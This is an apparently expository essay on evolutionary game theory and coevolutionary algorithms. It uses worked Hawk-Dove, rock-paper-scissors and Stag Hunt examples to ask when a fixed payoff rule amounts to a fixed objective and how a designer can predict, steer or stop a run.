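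The function is fixed, as the reply states, but this is consistent with the premises of the population argument. The function determines which number is better for each number the partner might have, such as 2. The run determines which number the partner actually has, and selection acts only on the comparison for that number. Similarly, a driver who always goes to the nearest unvisited town never changes the road map, but each trip changes which town is nearest.

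Richter's conclusion partly supports both sides. He writes that the coevolutionary process creates the landscape in which the search takes place, so the problem and the method of solving it are no longer strictly separate, but that the objective landscape still sets the background and framework.

The defender can add that the designer also chose the starting population and the rules that move the slice. Anyone who knows these can work out that the share of Hawks in the truncation example will go from 10 to 20, 40, 80, 60 and back to 20 percent. The population is therefore an intermediate step in a calculation that the designer set up. This is true, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a step can be endogenous and still follow from the starting conditions. Hawks lose their advantage at 80 percent because selection has made them common, and that explanation holds even if the designer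 predicted it.

### What the two sides still disagree about

By this point both sides accept the same mathematics, in which the function is fixed, the ranking it gives depends on the population, and selection helps produce the population.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as specifying fitness. If a rule that covers every possible population is enough, the designer of a Hawk-Dove game specified both the ranking at 10 percent Hawks and the opposite ranking at 90 percent. If a specification has to rank individuals independently of the population, nobody specified fitness in that game, because it has no such ranking. Either usage is reasonable, and the choice doesn't change any prediction about a run.

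Under either usage, which type selection favours next depends on both the payoffs the designer sets and the current mix of the population. At 90 percent Hawks, Doves are fitter under the original payoffs. If the injury is reduced from 4 to 1 in that same population, Hawks become fitter, by 0.65 to 0.1. Hawks are also fitter under the original payoffs when their share falls to 10 percent.

The more substantial disagreement is about whether the designer should get credit for populations that nobody foresaw. In a game with two types, the designer can calculate every population in advance and choose the payoffs based on the rankings they would produce. For Reynolds's tag players, the practical way to find out which opponents will appear is to run the program. His payoff rule determined how well any player would do against those opponents, but he wrote it without knowing which ones would appear.

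## When a fixed game is equivalent to a fixed objective

In the Hawk-Dove table, the population can reverse the ranking of the two types when the injury is 4 but not when it is 1. How far the designer determines what is fit therefore depends partly on the game, and for simple games anyone can work this out before the run. Some payoff rules rank individuals in the same order in every population. Under others the order changes, but selection still increases one fixed function of the population's composition. Many games have neither property. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, argue that evolution is exactly equivalent to optimisation only in narrow classes of games.

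Most of the mathematics assumes that everyone meets everyone, that fitness is the average payoff, and that each strategy's share of the population follows the replicator equation. Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005) state in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution* that the standard selection method in evolutionary game theory is equivalent to copying in proportion to fitness. Results derived from the replicator equation may not hold under other copying rules.

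### Games with a fixed ranking

The simplest case is a payoff that adds a term for the individual's own quality to a term for the opponent. If *a*(*i*,*j*) is the payoff to type *i* against type *j*, then

*a*(*i*,*j*) = *q*(*i*) + *h*(*j*)

Suppose two archers shoot at separate targets, and each one's score is their own points minus the other's. Against any given opponent, an archer who averages 50 points will score 6 more on average than one who averages 44. The opponent's points lower everyone's fitness by the same amount, so they cancel out when selection compares individuals.

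Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, calls the two parts of this sum a constant game, in which an individual's payoff depends only on its own behaviour, and a passive game, in which its own behaviour doesn't affect its payoff. He states that, if payoffs vary smoothly with the population, fitness differences are the same in every population exactly when the game is the sum of a constant game and a passive one. Under the replicator equation, a population playing such a game evolves as if the designer had scored each member separately by its quality *q*.

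The ranking of two types is also fixed under a weaker condition, that one scores higher than the other against every opponent. With an injury of 1, a Hawk meets this condition, because it gets 0.5 more than a Dove against a Hawk and 1 more against a Dove. Chess ratings have the same property. Under the usual formula, a player rated 2000 is expected to score 91 percent against a 1600 and 50 percent against another 2000, while a player rated 1800 is expected to score 76 and 24 percent against the same opponents.

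A fixed ranking requires comparing how players do against the same opponents, not just who is favoured when they meet. Suppose A beats B and C 51 percent of the time each, while B beats C 99 percent of the time. In a population made up almost entirely of Cs, B wins about 99 percent of its games and A wins about 51 percent, so selection favours B even though A is favoured when the two meet.

Wiegand's *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2003) summarises a formal study that he and Sean Luke published in 2002. They found that the order relationships among payoffs can reveal how an algorithm will behave, and that in certain cases single-population coevolution has the same dynamics as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

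A fixed game can be equivalent to a fixed objective when the better of any two types scores strictly higher against every opponent. Reynolds's tournaments and Hillis's truncation selection use only the order of the scores. If everyone meets the same opponents, that order is the same in every population. Given the same random draws, the algorithm therefore selects the same individuals as it would if each type had a fixed quality score. Copying in proportion to fitness also uses the size of the scores, so the population can still change the speed of selection.

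A fixed ranking of this kind also holds under most combining rules. If one individual does at least as well as another against every opponent, its average, worst and best results are at least as high. Its score under competitive fitness sharing is also at least as high, because it beats every opponent the other beats.

The designer has the strongest claim to have specified fitness in these games, but the ranking can still fail to guide selection. In Watson and Pollack's simplest numbers game, the populations sometimes disengaged even though the higher number always won. And if each individual meets only a few random opponents, a weaker one with easy opponents can outscore a stronger one with hard opponents.

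### The function that selection climbs in Hawk-Dove

The original Hawk-Dove table, with an injury of 4, has no fixed ranking. If *x* is the share of Hawks, their lead over Doves is 1 − 2*x*, which changes sign at one half. Yet selection increases the same function throughout:

*V*(*x*) = *x* − *x*²

The slope of this function is 1 − 2*x*, which equals the Hawks' fitness lead over Doves. Selection therefore raises the Hawks' share where the slope is positive and lowers it where the slope is negative. Both changes increase *V*, which is highest at 50 percent Hawks, where selection stops. A function of the population's composition that selection always increases is called a potential.

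The potential differs from the population's average payoff, which is

*x*(2 − 3*x*) + (1 − *x*)(1 − *x*) = 1 − 2*x*²

| Share of Hawks | Potential | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.09 | −0.62 |

When a population starts with 10 percent Hawks, the potential rises from 0.09 to 0.25 while the average payoff falls by almost half. When it starts with 90 percent Hawks, the same potential rises as the share of Hawks falls, and the average payoff rises from −0.62 to 0.5. The average payoff would be highest with no Hawks.

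The average payoff can fall because selection depends on a type's own payoff, not on how its spread affects everyone else. In a large population with 10 percent Hawks, replacing one Dove with a Hawk raises that individual's payoff by 0.8. The others lose 1.2 in total because they now have one more Hawk to meet. Selection therefore favors the Hawk even though the population's total payoff falls by 0.4.

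A small change to the table makes the potential easier to interpret. Suppose the designer adds 2 to every payoff against a Hawk:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 2 | 1 |

Because Hawks and Doves get the same bonus for meeting a Hawk, the Hawks' lead is still 1 − 2*x* and the replicator equation gives the same path. But the average payoff is now 1 + 2(*x* − *x*²), which rises whenever the potential does. As the share of Hawks grows from 10 to 50 percent, the average payoff rises from 1.18 to 1.5, whereas it fell under the original table.

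In the new table, both players in an encounter always get the same payoff, 2 if they are different types and 1 if they are the same. Selection in the original game therefore acts as if it rewarded encounters between different types. The potential is half the share of encounters that pair a Hawk with a Dove. This objective follows from the four payoffs in the original table, although the table describes fighting over a resource and nobody wrote the objective into it.

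This partly supports each side of the dispute. The designer did fix an objective and could have calculated it in advance. However, that objective ranks whole populations, not individual strategies such as Hawk and Dove. A rise in it also doesn't show that the population is doing well. Sandholm explains that a potential captures only relative payoffs, whereas efficiency also depends on average payoffs.

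In a partnership game, both players always get the same payoff. Schlag (1994), in *Evolution in Partnership Games, an Equivalence Result*, proved that in symmetric partnership games, a population returns to its original state under the replicator equation after a small disturbance exactly when it is evolutionarily stable, meaning that it can resist a small group of invaders. Most contests in competitive coevolution are unlike partnership games, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

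Whether selection increases the potential also depends on the copying rule. It does so under any smooth rule that moves the shares in a direction positively correlated with payoffs. Truncation selection moves the shares in the right direction but can overshoot. For example, when it doubles the Hawks' share from 40 to 80 percent, the potential falls from 0.24 to 0.16.

### A test for three types

Every game with two types has a potential of this kind, because the population can move only back and forth along a line, and some function has the right slope at each point. With three types, the population can move in a loop, so a potential exists only if the rises and falls around every loop cancel out, as they do on a walk that ends where it began.

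Sandholm defines a potential game as one in which a single function's slopes match the differences in payoff in every possible direction. He characterises these games by a symmetry condition. If fitness is an average over a payoff table, the condition means that for every three types *i*, *j* and *k*,

*a*(*i*,*j*) + *a*(*j*,*k*) + *a*(*k*,*i*) = *a*(*i*,*k*) + *a*(*k*,*j*) + *a*(*j*,*i*)

The left side adds the payoffs in one direction around the loop, and the right side adds them in the other direction. The altered Hawk-Dove table shows why the test works. A table has a potential of this kind if adding a constant to each column can turn it into a partnership game. This requires the gap between what *i* gets from *j* and what *j* gets from *i* to equal the difference between two constants, one for each type. Those differences cancel around any loop, so the two sums must be equal.

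A game with two types has no loop of three, so it can't fail the test. A game with three types has to satisfy one equation, and a game with ten has to satisfy 36 independent ones. A table of random payoffs for ten types would almost certainly violate some of them, which supports the claim by Lechon-Alonso and colleagues that a typical game has no exact equivalent in optimisation. But designers don't usually fill in tables at random, and a rule like the archers' satisfies all 36 equations however many points the archers score.

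Rock-paper-scissors fails the condition when a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. With the moves in the order rock, paper, scissors, the left side is −3 because rock loses to paper, paper loses to scissors and scissors loses to rock. The right side is three wins, which total 3.

The ranking in this game changes with the population:

| Shares of rock, paper, scissors | Rock's fitness | Paper's fitness | Scissors' fitness |
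|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Under the replicator equation, the first population, where paper leads, turns into the second, where scissors leads. The average payoff is always zero, so each type's share grows at a proportional rate equal to its fitness. Because the three fitnesses add up to zero, the product of the three shares stays constant, at 0.03 in both rows. The population moves around the closed curve where the product has that value, passes through a mix where rock leads, and returns to its starting point.

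No potential of any kind can exist here. If selection always increased some fixed function, that function would have a higher value when the population returned to its starting state than when it left, even though the state was the same.

Lechon-Alonso and colleagues describe this behaviour for two-player zero-sum games in general, where one side's gain equals the other's loss. If the game has an equilibrium that includes every type, a population under the replicator equation keeps returning close to its starting composition. Otherwise, selection eliminates at least one type, and the shares of the surviving types keep cycling. When the population changes in steps, it moves away from the equilibrium. For example, if the designer adds 2 to each score and copies each type in proportion to the result, the first population becomes 47.5 percent rock, 34.5 percent paper and 18 percent scissors.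 The product of the three shares falls slightly, to 0.0295, as the population moves a little further from equal shares.

When a game fails the test, the population doesn't always go in circles. If a win is worth 2 and a loss −1, rock-paper-scissors still fails, with −3 on one side of the test and 6 on the other. But the product of the shares rises until the three types are equally common. Sandholm calls this version "good" rock-paper-scissors. In the version he calls "bad", a loss subtracts more than a win adds, so the product falls and the population spirals outwards. The same types beat each other in every version, so knowing who beats whom isn't enough to predict where selection leads.

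Chess ratings fail the test too. A player rated 2000 is expected to score 26 percentage points above even against a player rated 1800, who is expected to do the same against a player rated 1600. The test would therefore require the 2000 player to score 52 points above even against the 1600 player, but the expected margin is only 41. The ranking is still fixed, and selection always raises the average rating. The game fails because the test requires one function to account for the exact size of every payoff difference, which a fixed ranking does not require.

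### What the test implies for zero-sum contests

In a symmetric zero-sum game, what *i* gets from *j* is the negative of what *j* gets from *i*. The three-type test then holds only if every payoff is a difference between two qualities:

*a*(*i*,*j*) = *q*(*i*) − *q*(*j*)

In Hawk-Dove, the ranking changes with the opponent, but the payoff differences still match the slopes of a single function. This can't happen in a zero-sum contest, which is a potential game only if it follows the archers' rule, where each player has a single quality number and every result is the gap between two of them. Tag is a zero-sum game once 50 percent is subtracted from each score, because the two players' scores always add up to 100 percent. It would therefore be a potential game only if its results, averaged over starting positions, followed the same rule.

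The same reasoning applies when two populations play a zero-sum game. In Hillis's experiment, every test case counted either for the network or against it. The game would have an exact potential only if each network's score were its own quality minus the difficulty of the tests, with every test equally hard for all networks. The tests could then never have singled out the flaw in a common design. Hillis's explanation of his success depends on the tests doing this, so a designer may have good reason to want a game without a fixed ranking.

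### Splitting a game into a ranking and a cycle

Many zero-sum contests combine differences in overall strength with cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues study the two separately in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). They define a cyclic game as one in which every player's payoffs average zero across all opponents. They write that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and StarCraft.

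*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and applies this split to preferences for training language models. Each type's rating is its average payoff against a population in which all types are equally common. The transitive part of the payoff between two types is the difference between their ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder. The cyclic part averages zero for every type against that population, and with the equal weights fixed, this is the only split with these properties.

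In a game with three types, A beats B by 4, B beats C by 4 and C beats A by 1. Each type's rating is its average margin against all three types, counting a draw against its own. A's rating is (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1.

| | Payoff to the first type | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **B against C** | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **C against A** | 1 | −2 | 3 |

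C has the lowest rating, but it is the fittest type in a population made up entirely of A. This happens only if the cyclic part is strong enough. If it were 0.4 instead of 3, A would do better than B, and B better than C, against every opponent. A game can therefore have a cyclic part and still have a fixed ranking.

The ratings also depend on how the designer counts types. Suppose the list contains C twice, under two names. Half the opponents in the average are now Cs, so A's rating falls to 0.5 and B's rises to 1. B then ranks above A, although no payoff has changed. The theorem weights all listed types equally, but the payoffs don't determine that choice of standard, as in the tie between Hawk and Dove. Any measure of how cyclic a game is depends on the choice of weights, unless the game has no cyclic part, because then all weights give the same rating differences.

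Cycles are a problem for self-play, a training method in which each new agent learns to beat the previous one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* describes self-play as generating a series of objectives instead of pursuing one specified in advance. It relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. In the example, self-play could go from C to B to A and back to C, with each new agent beating the previous one but no overall improvement.

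*A-PSRO* (2023) states that real-world games typically contain both parts, and that training methods that follow the local slope often stall among the cycles. It uses Czarnecki and colleagues' comparison of such games to a spinning top, whose height represents overall strength and whose width represents cycles among strategies.

In a small example from Lechon-Alonso and colleagues, 800 randomly generated agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One attribute predicted the results fairly well, but there were upsets. These don't prove that the game had cycles, because they depended on a second attribute, and a ranking based on both might remove some of them.

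Lechon-Alonso and colleagues propose a replacement for the picture of a population climbing a hill in zero-sum games. They rewrite these games as a sum of simple cyclic games called disc games. Each player becomes a point on each disc, and for players at a given distance from the centre, the largest wins come against opponents a quarter turn away. The replicator equation then describes a set of linked oscillators, somewhat like connected pendulums. This description is exact for some games and approximate for others, but it can represent populations that settle as well as those that keep circling.

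### The same question in biology

Biologists often predict evolution by asking which trait maximises some quantity, such as lifetime reproduction. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, asked when this method is valid. They consider a population with one resident type and ask whether a rare newcomer can invade the environment the residents have created.

Suppose food is the only thing limiting growth, and more food helps every type. Type A needs 5 units of food to maintain its numbers, and type B needs 3. A population of As eats until 5 units are left, which is enough for B to grow. B then reduces the food to 3 units, and A dies out. The same comparison works for any number of types, so selection has a fixed objective, which is to survive on as little food as possible. As in the Hawk-Dove game, selection can leave the population worse off, because each successful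 invader leaves less food than the type it replaces.

Metz and his colleagues found that a fixed objective exists only if the environment affects growth through effectively a single number, and always in the same direction. Predators can break this condition. If type A needs less food but type B is better at escaping them, B may be able to invade where predators are common, and A where they are rare. If the resident type affects the number of predators as well as the amount of food, each type may create the conditions in which the other can invade.

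## What it takes for a designer to control the outcome

In a game with a fixed ranking or a potential, a designer can work out in advance which way selection will push. Whether this gives the designer control depends on what "control" means, and people use the word in at least four ways. Authorship means having written the rules. Prediction means knowing what the rules will lead to. Steering means being able to change the rules so that the run reaches a result chosen beforehand. A veto means being able to stop the run or throw away its results.

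A designer can write the payoff rules without being able to predict the outcome, predict it without being able to steer it, and steer it without being able to stop the run. Someone who fills a payoff table with random numbers may have no idea what it will produce. A contest organiser who has promised not to change the scoring can calculate that a Hawk-Dove population will settle at 50 percent Hawks, but can't move it to 25 percent. If the contest runs on other people's computers, an organiser who is free to set fines may be able to reach 25 percent but be unable to end the contest or delete a program. Someone with access to the power switch can stop a run even if they can't predict or steer it.

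### Predicting where a run will end

A fixed game can have several possible end points. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose these are the payoffs:

| | Against a Stag hunter | Against a Hare hunter |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunter** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare hunter** | 3 | 3 |

If *x* is the share of Stag hunters, their fitness is 4*x* and a Hare hunter's is always 3, so Stag hunters are fitter only when they make up more than 75 percent of the population. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with 76 percent Stag hunters ends up with almost only Stag hunters and an average fitness of about 4, while one that starts with 74 percent ends up with almost only Hare hunters and an average of 3. The designer can predict the result from the starting population, although in a small population near the threshold,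 chance during copying could lead to either result.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) follows learners from four starting points in a more elaborate stag hunt. The learners reach the better equilibrium only from the starting point already close to it, and they reach the worse one from the other three.

In some games, knowing the starting point approximately isn't enough to predict the outcome. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn a version of rock-paper-scissors by adjusting how often they use each move. When the game was zero-sum, learning could follow a regular or chaotic path, depending on the starting point. As *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) explains, the two kinds of path lie so close together that nobody can say in advance which kind an arbitrary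 starting point will produce. On a chaotic path, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every round, forecasting ten rounds further requires knowing the starting point about 1,000 times as precisely. A designer can repeat a computer run exactly by reusing the same random numbers, but this doesn't help predict the first run.

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) drew payoffs at random, held them fixed and let the players learn. Some games had one resting point, some had several, and others cycled or became chaotic. In games with many possible moves, the range of learning settings that led to a stable resting point shrank to zero as the number of players grew. Each player is a separate learner, so a contest between two populations is closer to a two-player game than to one with hundreds of players. Designers also don't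 usually draw payoffs at random, so this is weak evidence about contests built for a purpose.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that, under a single payoff table, the replicator equation can carry out any computation that a computer program can. Each program and its input correspond to a starting mix of types, and the program finishes with a particular output if and only if the population enters a particular region. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, so a designer who fixed every payoff in this table would still have no general method for telling whether a given starting mix will ever lead the population to a given region.

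The proof assumes continuous time and unlimited precision, which real runs don't have. For a related learning method that works in steps, Andrade and colleagues could show only that it can simulate computations of limited length. The result also doesn't make particular games such as Hawk-Dove any harder to predict.

### Predicting only the destination

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that no learning rule of a very broad kind leads players to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. It is the usual prediction of where players will end up, but a designer who ignores the path they take cannot always rely on it.

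The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the Nash equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all strategies has no hole in it. To bring every starting point to the loop in the required sense, a learning rule would have to do something like shrinking a rubber sheet onto its own rim without tearing it, which is impossible. So under any such rule, some starting points make the players cycle, settle on something that is not an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium they had reached.

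The theorem covers rules that are continuous, involve no chance and depend only on the current strategies. Most coevolutionary algorithms draw opponents and mutations at random, and some keep archives, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Milionis and colleagues note that random processes can almost certainly converge to approximate equilibria.

The game in the proof is also degenerate, meaning it depends on exact numerical coincidences among the payoffs that almost any small change would remove. For every game without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that works by picking one equilibrium and moving straight toward it. However, nobody knows a method that finds an equilibrium efficiently in every game. The team also proved a version of the theorem that still holds after small changes to the payoffs, but it concerns convergence to the whole set of approximate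 equilibria.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) narrowed the claim further in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* by pointing out that the original theorem also needs a strict definition of convergence. If the players only have to end up at some equilibrium, a rule that moves them straight towards a chosen one works in every game, including the degenerate one. They describe two families of rules that reach equilibria and prove that computing even a single step of either is intractable under standard assumptions. They conjecture that this holds for every rule that always reaches an equilibrium.

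The main obstacle for a designer may be how much calculation a forecast takes. These results concern rules that must work in all games, whereas a designer needs a forecast for only one. But they do mean that the designer can't calculate an equilibrium and assume that selection will reach it.

### Steering with a fixed fine

A designer who understands a game and can edit its payoffs can often choose the result. Suppose the designer charges every Hawk a fixed fine *t* in each encounter. A Hawk's fitness is now 2 − 3*x* − *t*, where *x* is the share of Hawks, and a Dove's is still 1 − *x*. The two are equal when

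*x* = (1 − *t*)/2

| Fine | Share of Hawks at equilibrium | Average payoff after the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |

A bonus works like a negative fine, so a bonus of 0.5 for each Hawk would give 75 percent Hawks. The designer can reach any mix by setting one number before the run, without looking at the population again.

A fine of 0.5 should produce 25 percent Hawks, but only if the designer has the other numbers right. If an injury subtracts 3 instead of 4, the same fine leaves 33 percent Hawks. The result also depends on the copying rule. Under truncation selection, which copies only the best-scoring half of the population, a population that starts with 10 percent Hawks goes to 20 and then 40 percent. Doves are then fitter and fill the whole best-scoring half, so the next generation has no Hawks.

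A designer who can watch the population can also raise the fine a little whenever Hawks exceed 25 percent and lower it whenever they fall below that. With small enough adjustments under the replicator equation, a population that starts near 25 percent settles there whether the injury is 3 or 4. The designer doesn't need to know the size of the injury, because the fine stops changing only when the share of Hawks is 25 percent.

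### Payments that depend on play

Zhang and colleagues study steering in a more general setting, where a mediator watches players repeat a game and can pay them extra, but can't fine them, remove them or end the game. The mediator knows the game but not how the players learn. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the players have no regret in the long run, meaning that each player's average payoff ends up at least as high as any single strategy would have earned if used throughout. According to Andrade and colleagues, the replicator equation belongs to a family of learning rules that meet this condition in continuous time. A small evolving population might not meet it, especially if the strategy it should learn has died out.

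The method is easy to see in the Stag Hunt. The mediator pays a Stag hunter 3 for meeting a Hare hunter, as compensation for going home with nothing, and adds a bonus of 0.1 in every encounter:

| | Against a Stag hunter | Against a Hare hunter |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunter** | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| **Hare hunter** | 3 | 3 |

Stag hunters are now fitter whatever their share of the population, so they take over from any starting mix that includes some of them. Each receives an average payment of 2.8 per encounter when they make up 10 percent of the population, but only 0.13 when they make up 99 percent, because they then rarely meet a Hare hunter.

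Zhang and colleagues prove that payments of this kind work in any game where each player makes a single choice, if the target is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The bonus can be smaller in longer games, so the average payment falls towards zero, but the total can still grow. Under their bound, playing 10,000 times as many rounds cuts the average to a tenth, so the total can rise 1,000-fold. They also show that a fixed total budget can't guarantee success, because no-regret players can take all the money and still spend all but a limited number of rounds at the wrong equilibrium.

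Games with several moves are harder to steer. If the mediator sees only the moves the players actually make, no fixed limit on a single payment is high enough for every game. Raising the limit as the game gets longer solves the problem.

A designer may also be unable to steer players to equilibria in which they randomise. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two players who each earn 1 for making the same choice and lose 1 for making different choices, while the mediator wants them to choose at random. Payments that shrink towards zero can't keep them choosing at random, so the mediator also needs to recommend moves to each player. This is consistent with the Hawk-Dove example because the designer there keeps charging the fine, and selection pushes the population back whenever it drifts from the chosen mix.

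### Whether steering needs a fixed rule

The payments in the Stag Hunt form an ordinary payoff rule. The designer can write the new payoff table before the run and leave it unchanged, and only the amount paid out varies with the population. With the adjustable fine, the rule itself varies, because a Hawk's fine for the same encounter can be larger in one generation than in the next. Zhang and colleagues also have a version in which the mediator computes the best equilibrium while steering towards it, so the payments change as the target changes.

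The new Stag Hunt table works because someone chose a target and knew enough about the game to make it the better choice against every opponent. Being fixed doesn't explain its success, since the original table was just as fixed, and under it a population with 74 percent Stag hunters lost them all. Someone who thinks the designer specifies fitness could add the history of the run to the inputs and call the adjustment procedure a fixed rule too, but that wouldn't explain why the steering worked.

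People often use coevolution because they lack this knowledge. Reynolds could have rewarded tag players for using the best strategy only because he already knew the perfect strategy for his simple vehicles. A designer who already knows the best strategy has little need to evolve it.

### Choosing who meets whom

Designers can also influence the outcome by choosing the opponents, without changing the payoffs. Suppose every individual in the original Hawk-Dove game plays half its encounters against the evolving population and half against a fixed panel with 75 percent Hawks. The population settles at 25 percent Hawks, because each individual then faces Hawks in half its encounters overall, the rate at which the two types are equally fit. A fine of 0.5 produces the same mix.

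A hall of fame, like the one in the Go experiment, applies this idea to opponents from earlier in the run. In Watson and Pollack's game, each individual is a pair of numbers, and two individuals are compared only on the number where they differ least. A (1, 6) beats B (4, 5), B beats C (2, 4) and C beats A. Suppose a population of Bs produces two mutants, A and a new individual D (5, 7). Both beat B, so selection does not favor D over A. If the hall of fame contains A, B and C, D beats all three, while A beats B, loses to C and draws with its own copy. D then scores higher than A, and the population can leave the cycle.

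This works because D exists. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, no move beats the other two. A hall of fame with one copy of each move gives every move an average score of zero, so the archive doesn't change their ranking, and the current population still determines which move selection favours.

The designer therefore needs a solution concept, a statement of which individuals or populations count as an answer to the problem. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves tie if the answer is the move with the best average result against all opponents, while the Nash equilibrium is an equal mix of the three. Yo and de Jong describe archives built for particular solution concepts, including MaxSolve for the best average result and the Nash Memory for Nash equilibria.

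The Nash Memory stores a mixture of strategies and revises it when a newcomer beats it. If only rock and paper have appeared so far, the best mixture is all paper. Scissors then beats that mixture, and the archive replaces it with an equal mix of all three, which no move can beat on average. The archive can do this only if it kept rock, even though rock looked useless once paper appeared.

Yo and de Jong report that such archives guarantee steady progress towards the chosen solution concept, as long as the algorithm keeps submitting sufficiently varied newcomers. The guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes, so it could take too long to be practical. The archive also can't supply a strategy that the run never discovers.

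A league extends the hall of fame by giving the designer more control over how often current agents play particular past ones. For example, a league can schedule more games against past agents that still beat the current ones. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, in a league. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) includes AlphaStar among the systems where researchers have seen problems such as cycling or instability, which playing against past opponents is meant to reduce.

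Halls of fame, specialised archives and leagues leave the result of each encounter unchanged. They give the designer more control by making an individual's fitness depend less on which opponents are currently common.

A designer can also use mutation to change the outcome without changing the payoffs. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, the population circles forever under the replicator equation. If a small fraction of each type's offspring turn into the other two types at equal rates, the circles shrink until all three types are equally common. However, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that other patterns of mutation can produce repeating cycles or chaos, and that mutation can also suppress chaos and lead to a Nash equilibrium.

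### Stopping a run and rejecting its results

Rejecting bad results can partly replace influencing how runs turn out. If one run in ten of a contest ends well, a designer who discards the bad results needs ten runs on average to get a good one, and doesn't have to predict or influence any of them. But the designer has to be able to recognise a good result.

According to Benford and Lehre, deciding when to stop a coevolutionary algorithm and what to take from its populations is a major open problem. In Cartlidge's phrase-matching run, the computer could stop when a string scored 19, but a tag player that scores 60 percent might be worse than one the algorithm discarded 50 generations earlier.

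Running a coevolutionary algorithm longer can make the result worse. Benford and Lehre studied whether two populations that have found a Nash equilibrium will keep it. Selection copies the equilibrium strategies and mutation damages some of the copies, so the populations lose the equilibrium if mutation is too strong compared with selection.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive the outcome can be to the mutation rate. Suppose each strategy is a string of 100 ones and zeros, and selection doubles the share of pairs in which both sides have the equilibrium strategy. If each character has a 1 percent chance of changing when copied, only about 13 percent of those pairs are copied intact, so their share falls to roughly a quarter of what it was. If the chance is 0.3 percent, about 55 percent are copied intact and the share grows by about a tenth. Benford and Lehre derive exact conditions of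 this kind for several selection methods. The designer can't simply make mutation as rare as possible, because the algorithm needs it to find new strategies.

### Testing whether the rule or the population is at fault

A run can produce a trait the designer didn't want for two reasons, which call for different repairs. The payoff rule may be misspecified, so that it rewards the trait whoever the opponents are. Or the rule may reward the trait only against the kinds of opponents that the run produced.

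The test proposed here for telling them apart is not an established procedure, although its parts are familiar:

1. Take two individuals that are as similar as possible, except that only one has the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze a set of opponents so that they no longer evolve.
3. Score both individuals against those opponents, using the same payoffs and combining rule as in the run.
4. Repeat this with very different opponents, such as the starting population, later generations, populations from other runs and opponents written by hand.

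If the trait raises the score against every set of opponents, the rule is the likely cause, but if it helps against some and hurts against others, the population is part of the cause.

Suppose the designer of a Hawk-Dove game doesn't want Hawks. The test compares a Hawk with a Dove against three frozen populations, for an injury of 1 and for the original injury of 4:

| Frozen opponents | Hawk's lead, injury of 1 | Hawk's lead, injury of 4 |
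|---|---|---|
| **All Doves** | 1 | 1 |
| **Half Hawks** | 0.75 | 0 |
| **All Hawks** | 0.5 | −1 |

With an injury of 1, a Hawk does better than a Dove against every opponent, so no hall of fame or league can fix the problem and the designer has to change the payoffs. With an injury of 4, the designer can change either the payoffs or the opponents. Similarly, in tag, a program that exploited a scoring fault to become immune to tags would gain against every opponent, while one that always dodged left might gain only against opponents that tend to overshoot to the right.

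Yo and de Jong's experiment is a precedent for testing against opponents outside the current population. Their candidates were rules for deciding whether a row of nine cells contains more ones or zeros, so there were only 512 possible tests. In each generation, they compared the candidates' scores against 64 evolving tests with their scores against all 512. Within a single run, the two scores could be negatively correlated in some generations. With the same total number of encounters, the runs with evolving tests still found better candidates than an ordinary algorithm that used all 512 tests every time. A fitness measure that depends on the population can therefore be worth using even if it is misleading in some generations.

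If the test finds one set of opponents against which the trait hurts, that is enough to show that the trait's value depends on who is present. In larger games, finding only sets against which it helps can't prove that it always will, because there may be an opponent that nobody has tried. In a game small enough to test every type, the designer can prove this if fitness is an average payoff, because a trait that helps against each type separately must also help against every mixture of them. Under fitness sharing, the designer also has to freeze and vary the individual's rivals, because they affect how much each win is worth.

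The test can also show that the trait doesn't help against anyone. In that case the trait may have spread by chance, through frequent mutation, or because it came with another trait that did help. Disengaged populations in Watson and Pollack's numbers game can get worse by chance.

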